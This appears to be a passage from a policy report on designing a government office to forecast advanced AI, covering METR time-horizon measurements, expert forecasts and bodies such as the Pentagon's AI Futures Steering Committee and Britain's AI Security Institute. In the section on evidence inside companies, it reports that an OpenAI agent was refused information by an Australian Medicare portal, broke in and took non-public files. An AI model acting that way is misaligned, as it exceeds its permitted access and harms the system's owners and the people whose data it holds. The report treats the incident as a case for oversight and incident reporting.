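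Congress therefore gets fresh advice each year from people who can explain what last year's report got wrong. But nobody has to respond to the report, and some thirty recommendations every autumn are easy to ignore. In November 2024 the commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Critics pointed out that the report gave little evidence that such a programme was needed or that China was running one. Congress did not create the programme. The commission could have returned the next year with better evidence, whereas a temporary one would have had to defend the proposal at most once.

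Its mandate also shapes its findings. A body created to monitor the dangers of a relationship with China will tend to report dangers, and its members are often people who were already worried. An AI commission created to monitor the dangers of AI, or to keep the United States ahead, would be suspected of similar bias.

Governments can close even permanent commissions. Britain set up the standing Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 1970. In 2000 it advised the government to plan for a 60% cut in carbon emissions by 2050, and ministers adopted that goal three years later. The coalition government closed the commission in 2011, partly on the grounds that other bodies now gave environmental advice. Unlike the royal commission, one of those bodies, the Climate Change Committee, had its own statute.

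Two American bills of September 2026 would create a standing Department of Artificial Intelligence with power to enforce safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. They would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written the rules. Neither has left committee, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. The pause would give AI companies a strong reason to want the department staffed quickly, an advantage few new agencies have. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

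Congress might instead set up a committee of its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in October Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Finland's Committee for the Future avoided most of this resistance by taking no bills away from other committees, but American legislators who want a select panel on AI probably want it to write laws.

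### A commission that designs its successor

Some temporary commissions have led to permanent offices. The 9/11 Commission proposed a single head for the intelligence agencies, and the Solarium Commission proposed a national cyber director. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, now work on AI for Trump and together run the Force's working group on the accord. Both offices are thus being used for a subject that the commissions hardly considered.

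The Solarium commissioners helped their proposal succeed by asking for one identifiable post and drafting the law for it, and the legislators among them pushed it through Congress within ten months. It also helped that the first director, Chris Inglis, had been a commissioner and already knew the strategy. The AI commission's equivalent proposal, a technology council under the vice president, had no such sponsors in Congress, and a president could set up or abandon such a council at will.

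However, a successor office may take over little of a commission's work. The national cyber director works for the president and has no duty to pursue the Solarium commission's recommendations or report on them, so private assessors still track their progress. Future legislation could require the successor to publish every year what has happened to each of the commission's proposals and which of them it no longer supports. That last requirement is important for AI, where some advice will be out of date before anyone carries it out.

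A commission usually closes on a fixed date whether or not anyone is ready to take over, as the AI commission did. Congress could write the sunset clause so that the commission keeps a small staff until its successor has a head and enough people to operate. That would give commissioners a reason to get the new office set up, and staff who know the reasoning behind the report could move straight into the new office. Opponents could still refuse to fund the office, but the commission would stay open as long as they did.

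The Force could do the same in the time it has left. Trump can, without legislation, tell Clayton to name an office to hold the Force's evidence, read the companies' audits and revise the Force's risk report. Another president could cancel the office just as easily. A commission of the kind Baird proposes could draft a statute for it, but the commission would probably finish long after February, and the field would have changed by then.

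## What assessing advanced AI demands of an office

An office assessing advanced AI would have needs that older foresight units did not, because most of those units studied subjects that change slowly and in public. For example, everyone who will be 65 in Finland in 2045 is already alive, and statisticians count them every year. Advanced AI can change a great deal between two meetings of an advisory board, and most of the evidence about it is held by a few private companies. Experts disagree by decades about when it will match human professionals, and many of them either work for those companies or campaign to slow them down.

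### How fast the subject moves

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unsupervised.

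In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months, which implies the following growth over three government timetables.

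| Timetable | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A 120-day task force | 1 doubling, or 2 times | 0.6 doublings, or 1.5 times |
| A two-year budget lead | 6 doublings, or 64 times | 3.4 doublings, or 11 times |
| A four-year review | 12 doublings, or 4,096 times | 6.9 doublings, or 116 times |

These figures are only illustrative, because the trend may not hold. If models could do eight-hour tasks when one four-year review began, the four-month trend implies that by the next review they could do tasks that would take a person about 16 working years. Nobody knows how to write such a task or time a person doing it. Planners also can't safely rely on one column, because the two differ by a factor of 35 after four years.

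The measure is already reaching its limits. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in the paper's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,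 but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An office could therefore trust METR's estimated rate of change more than any single horizon estimate.

Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts their 50% horizon on the company's own work at perhaps two or three hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the benchmark misleads and that the gap between it and real work is growing. But OpenAI's figures have risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

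Expert opinion can change just as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small American group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months later, the group brought its main forecast forward by about a year. An annual report published in September would have been out of date on the group's views for most of the following year.

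An AI office would therefore need to revise its main forecasts every few months, and sooner after a surprise. It would also need people and money that it could move to a new subject without waiting for the next budget.

### Evidence inside companies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it some information. The agent broke in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

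News of the breach took about three months to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI seems to have been unaware of the breach for nearly eight weeks, and had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It then waited four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

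Each delay needs a different remedy. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten the four weeks that OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It would not shorten the eight weeks before the company noticed. For that, companies would have to search their own records sooner. The government was at fault for the nine-day delay, and a named contact would have prevented most of it.

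OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned to give notice even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

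Besides learning from incident reports what has gone wrong, an assessment office has to know how quickly unreleased models are improving. Outsiders have come closest to finding this out at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where four METR researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to staff, results from unreleased models, and information on training and computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

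Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The company said the material could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. The hidden evidence also matters to the conclusion, because someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

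OpenAI has been more open about its own research. It has published its agents' success rates and figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A law requiring every company to disclose the same things would remove much of that disadvantage. OpenAI says laboratories should have to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

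Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR, which depends on each company's goodwill, with bank examiners, who are expected to be independent. An assessment office would need the legal right bank examiners have to see confidential records, including results from unreleased models. It would also need the right to publish its conclusions without the company's consent.

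Disclosure would be harder to enforce outside the United States, because most of the companies are American. An Australian office could ask its government to make disclosure a condition of public contracts, or it could share findings with an American counterpart. Either way, it would see less than an office in the companies' home country.

### Forecasts decades apart

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100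 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

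The differing definitions do not explain the gap. The AI Futures Project expects its white-collar milestone much sooner, even though that milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, a higher standard of ability than the institute's 90th percentile. The institute's conditions on cost and agreement among panellists would push its dates back, but hardly by twenty years. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so some members may have changed their minds.

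The two groups' records help somewhat in choosing between them. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a small example from the institute's survey, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a reading of just over three hours before the survey closed.

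The AI Futures Project also underestimated the pace of progress. Even its most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up it now infers from METR's report. That report was also the biggest single reason for its new forecast, so much of the recent alarm rests on a partly redacted estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3. An office that treated METR, the AI Futures Project and the bloggers who followed them as separate sources would count the same evidence several times. Todd's scoring covers only a year and a half, and accuracy about the next benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy about the next twenty years.

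When forecasts differ this much, an office should put the same precisely worded question to every forecaster and publish each group's range, with its date and the evidence behind it. It should not average the forecasts, because the midpoint between 2027 and 2050 is about 2038, a year that neither group thinks most likely. It should then give its own probabilities, which the Finnish government's scenarios lack, and publish a score for their accuracy as events settle the questions. Questions about the next year or two are the most useful, because their answers can show which group is closer to the truth while there is still time to act.

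Ministers would also need to know which decisions depend on when AGI arrives. A law giving the state access to company data is worth having whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, but a thirty-year pension plan that relies on taxes from office work could fail badly if the AI Futures Project is right. The office should give separate forecasts for a world in which governments slow development and one in which they do not. Otherwise, if a government heeded a warning and slowed development, the office would look wrong.

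### Who would work there, and for whom

METR's study of Anthropic took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks for one question at one company. Doing the same at five companies twice a year would take 440 person-weeks, or about ten people working full-time. Singapore's whole futures centre had nine staff in 2019. METR credits 11 people on its November update, which covers only publicly available models.

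AI cannot yet do much of the work of assessing advanced AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The office would have to hire people whom the laboratories also want. Mother Jones describes their field as a small world in which a circle of non-profits worried about existential risk dominates the discussion of safety. People often move between government, non-profits and companies. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the US government's AI institute, now sits on OpenAI's board. Excluding everyone with such a history would leave few people able to do the job, so the office would do better to bar staff from owning shares in AI companies, publish their past employers, and hire people who disagree with one another.

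The sponsors have interests too. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and before METR published its conclusions, Anthropic's chief executive had called for AI development to slow down. The AI Futures Project urges a pause in the same post that presents its forecast. That gives readers who oppose a pause a reason to dismiss the forecast, even if its numbers are right.

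A government committed to winning an AI race would create a similar problem in the opposite direction, because it would welcome findings that rivals are close behind and resent findings that its own companies are moving too fast. The office's remit should therefore be a question, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two, five and ten years, with no position on whether the country should speed up or slow down. Staff could set out policy options in a separate document, so that a minister who rejected every option would still have to deal with the forecast.

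### Proposals, and the case for an existing body

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this job. The closest is already law, in the defence act that Congress passed in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI to study the technology's path, including towards AGI, and the progress of rival countries. But the committee serves the armed forces, and the law ends it after 2027.

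In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would supply the information powers, though mainly for testing present systems. The bipartisan commission that Baird wants would have a broader subject but would dissolve after reporting. OpenAI's proposed reporting duty would produce useful data but would not set up a body to assess it. None of these plans would create a permanent civilian office to judge where AI is heading.

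The best argument for using an existing body is that it saves time. If a legislature took a year to pass a law and a new office took another year to recruit, there would be six doublings on the four-month trend before the first report. An existing institute would already have security clearances, some technical staff and contacts at the companies, and a new office would compete with it for the same few people.

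Inside a technical body, urgent work would probably crowd out long-range work, as it has in older foresight units. The parent ministry may also have the job of promoting AI. A compromise would be to put the long-range team inside the technical body but give it its own posts and head, and the right to publish. Britain's Foresight team has lasted in much this way, inside an office that ministers need for other reasons.

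### Features that would meet these needs, and where they collide

| What the office needs | Feature that would provide it | What that feature conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts revised every few months | A standing office with multi-year funding, and reviews that events can trigger | A duty to respond, since ministers cannot answer four reports a year with care |
| Company data | A statute with powers to demand information | Publication, and frank conversations with company staff |
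| An honest account of disagreement | Published probabilities, with a duty on ministers to state their own assumptions | Direct access to a leader who wants one number |
| Specialists who stay | Long technical careers, with generalists on rotation | A wide network of former staff in the ministries |
| No stake in racing or slowing down | A neutral remit, and a head whom both main parties accept | A place at the centre of government, close to a leader who has chosen a side |

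Some of these conflicts have workable solutions. Ministers could reply once a year, and within thirty days if the office's central forecast moved by more than an agreed amount. This would keep the replies manageable and draw attention to large changes in the forecast. But there would still be no agreed national target behind the forecast, so the duty to reply would be weaker than in climate law.

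Secrecy is a harder problem. The office could publish its probabilities and methods, but show the companies' evidence only to a small committee of legislators with security clearance. The public would still have to trust people it could not check, as it now has to trust METR. But those people would answer to parliament, and companies could not choose which of the office's conclusions to redact.

Legal powers could also make company staff less candid with the office. Anthropic's staff talked to METR's researchers, who were invited guests, and might have said less to officials who could fine their employer. Australia and other countries considering mandatory reporting could leave fines to a regulator and bar the office from passing on what it hears in interviews. Lawyers would still advise employees to be careful, and the office might sometimes learn of a danger that the regulator needed to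 know about. The law would have to specify in advance when the office must disclose what it heard, and staff would consider that exception when deciding what to say.

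## How existing AI bodies measure up

Of the public bodies already working on advanced AI, the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has the remit closest to long-range assessment. Senator Mike Rounds first proposed it in *S. 2604* (2025) as the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee. Congress created it under its new name that December, through section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. An earlier version of the act defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The final text uses the term without defining it, so the committee can choose its own definition, and a very demanding one would let it report that AGI is remote.

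### Thirteen officials and one report

The act names 13 officials as members, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs lead the committee together. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance) and the department's chief AI officer.

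Only adding the secretary himself would make the group more senior. But the list leaves out the under secretary for policy, whose office usually ran the four-yearly defence reviews, and the director of the weapons-testing office. The secretary can add both. He can also add people from regional innovation networks, which may include companies and universities, but the law does not require any outsiders.

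The committee must analyse how AI models may develop over several time horizons, including technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new chip designs. It must assess how rivals may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI. It must also write a policy for adopting systems more capable than any that exist, work out how such systems would affect commanders, and find ways to defend against rivals' versions.

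Few foresight units have had as good a link to budgeting as this committee. The Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member, and the committee's strategy must estimate the funding, people and infrastructure that AI will need and set measurable goals to guide the department's budget decisions.

The law is much weaker on what the committee must produce. The committee has to meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary has to send Congress one report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee then continues until 31 December 2027, but nobody has to report again or update the forecast. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three- to sevenfold in those 11 months.

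*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes another body that the same act provides for, a team that will assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. The team runs until the end of 2030, three years after the long-range body ends, and must brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone.

The act also gives the steering committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and his colleagues think the committee could still be useful, because Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for attention and a report to Congress would push leaders to prepare for advanced AI. But they warn that busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hard disagreements.

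Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and a member of the steering committee, said he could load the papers for an annual report to Congress into an AI system and have a draft in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). The appeal is understandable, since the Pentagon had to send Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Michael was not talking about the committee's work, and AI may well help the committee summarise evidence. But a draft built from the department's existing papers will mostly repeat what the department already believes, and the committee's job includes asking whether those beliefs will still hold in five years.

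### Has the committee met?

The law required the secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and his colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that the committee had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The act does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so it may be meeting in private. If it started on time and meets only as often as required, it will have met three or four times before its report is due.

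Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, is a member of the committee by law. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) for a House hearing on 14 May, he discussed seven fast-track AI projects, the use of AI to choose targets in the war with Iran, and plans for data centres on military land. He did not mention the committee. This is weak evidence that it did not exist, since he was there to discuss his own office's programmes, but it suggests that the committee was not among his priorities.

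In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth with questions for the committee, reproduced in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks asked how well the United States can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, and whether it could detect secret AI development from signs such as power use or chip shipments. He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country would gain a lasting lead. These questions are better than the act's own because each could have an answer that later turns out right or wrong. Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days, but neither he nor the Pentagon seems to have said publicly whether it took place.

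Even a diligent committee would struggle to be neutral about the pace of AI. Its members work for Hegseth, whose January 2026 AI strategy says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The strategy also set up a board to remove whatever slows the department's use of AI. Kraus thinks the framework that the act requires for assessing the Pentagon's AI models might therefore be less focused on safety than its wording suggests.

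### What the next defence act might change

The defence act for fiscal 2027 could extend the steering committee's life. The Senate Armed Services Committee has published a summary of its version, whose AI section covers autonomous weapons, security standards for AI agents and the loss of human skills. The summary lists no change to the steering committee, but it may leave out small amendments.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of the House, offered a much more ambitious plan in June. Harrigan's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would create a lasting "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer. Its staff would define tiers of AGI, run war games on possible crises and write response plans. A dedicated cell would assess China's progress at least once a year, and the Pentagon would report to Congress annually.

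Harrigan also dealt with staffing in unusual detail. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or equivalent experience. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress every year how many posts it had authorised and filled, how long people stayed and how its pay compared with private-sector pay. Staff could take placements of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories to keep their knowledge current, though this would probably make them somewhat less independent.

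Harrigan also wants the same officials to judge whether the Pentagon should run its own secret project to build AGI. If they recommended one, they would have a stake in forecasts that made it look necessary.

It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Either way, both houses still had to agree on a common text when Congress returned after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with a disputed defence spending bill. If the current Congress fails to pass the act, the new Democratic majorities will have to start again in January, the month the steering committee's report is due.

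### Ten posts, three people

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division shows what can happen when an office has an AI mandate but too few staff. In 2022 the Pentagon put the division in charge of ensuring that the armed forces use AI responsibly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an October 2026 GAO report on the division. By February the division had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

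The division also organises a council of officials from across the department, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The gap shows how easily a committee stops meeting when its few organisers have more urgent work. The steering committee must meet quarterly by law, but it too relies on borrowed staff, and nobody has to tell Congress if it misses a meeting.

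The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing and give the council a formal charter. A charter would make the council harder to overlook, but it would not fill the seven vacant posts. The technology the division oversees has spread quickly. According to Stanley, by May the Pentagon's AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents.

The division's parent office has also lost rank. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, which was meant to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon placed it under the under secretary for research. Some analysts feared this would bury its work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change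 had helped the office move faster. Both could be right, since an office can deliver new tools faster while its small oversight team gets less attention.

In November 2026 the parent office became the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Pentagon said the office's mission had not changed. Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, while keeping the old legal definition, so the new term covers both spam filters and systems that outperform every human expert. If the steering committee follows the order, it will need another term for what Congress asked it to forecast.

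### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has the technical staff that the Pentagon's bodies lack. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. During 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year. With these resources it could hire researchers from leading companies and test several developers' models before release.

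The companies give the institute access by agreement, so they can limit what it sees or stop cooperating. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make the companies' commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Binding commitments would have secured its access, and arm's-length status would have made it harder for ministers to interfere with its findings. The government does not seem to have introduced a bill to do either.

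Since Andy Burnham's reorganisation of July 2026, the centre of government has been responsible for the institute. Ministers there can act quickly on a warning. The institute is probably less likely to be closed there than the British strategy units were, because every prime minister will want to know whether a new model is dangerous.

Long-range assessment is a small part of the institute's work. In December 2025 it published a trends report that used two years of its own tests to show how quickly AI had improved in fields such as cyber security and biology. These measurements are an excellent basis for a forecast, but they describe the past. The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts summarise the evidence for governments.

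The Government Office for Science prepared the British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of the 2023 summit on AI safety. The British team that sees unreleased models is therefore separate from the one that knows how to write about the next decade.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Joe Biden's administration set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but he kept the institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its present name and a remit with more weight on national security and on protecting American companies from foreign regulation. It survived the change of governing party by taking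 on the new government's aims, and it continued to test models.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Center test major new models before and after release, again voluntarily. Its funding has been much smaller than its British counterpart's. In 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. The Center reports through the head of NIST to the commerce secretary, whose department also promotes American exports, including AI.

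The Center mostly assesses systems that already exist. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found the DeepSeek models behind on performance, cost and security. Such tests can help answer the steering committee's question about rivals, but the Center has a duty to promote American AI, so it will have trouble convincing sceptics of that finding. The tests also show only where DeepSeek stood when it released those models.

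In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills that would have established the institute in law, and several leading AI companies supported the idea. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, and Lutnick changed the institute's name and remit five months later. A statute would have made that harder to do without Congress, but it would not have improved the institute's access to models, because both bills kept testing voluntary. The Center still appears to have no founding law.

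### Scores

| Feature | Pentagon steering committee | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Yes, but it expires in December 2027 | No, ministers can reorganise it themselves | No, only its parent agency has one |
| Own staff and money | No, it borrows both | Yes, with a large technical team | Partly, with a small budget inside NIST |
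| Access to leaders | Yes, the deputy secretary is a co-chair | Partly, it is at the centre but has no guaranteed hearing | Partly, through NIST and the commerce secretary |
| Link to the budget | Yes, the finance chief is a member | No, it has no formal part in spending decisions | No, it has no formal part in spending decisions |
| Right to company data | No, the act grants none | No, companies choose what to share | No, companies choose what to share |
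| Long-range forecasts | Yes, the act requires them | Partly, it measures trends up to the present | Little, it tests existing systems |
| Regular revision | No, it owes one report | Partly, it publishes often but has no duty to | No, it publishes when it chooses |
| Duty on government to respond | No, though its members could act on the findings themselves | No | No |
| Neutral on the pace of AI | No, its members answer to a secretary committed to speed | Partly, it focuses on security, but its government wants growth from AI | No, it also promotes American AI |

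The entries for the steering committee are based on the text of the act, because there is no public evidence of what the committee has done. The institutes' scores on company data may be slightly too low, since both have tested unreleased models though no law entitles them to. But neither has an equivalent of the EU's arrangement, in which an alert from a scientific panel can lead officials to demand documents from a company.

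The steering committee and the Center could make up for some of each other's weaknesses, since the committee has powerful readers and a duty to forecast, and the Center has tested the models. The act does not connect them, however. The secretary can add committee members from the rest of the Pentagon or from innovation networks, but the Center belongs to the Commerce Department and would have to take part as a guest. Michael is well placed to invite it. He sits on the committee by law and is a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose own report is due 12 days after the committee's.
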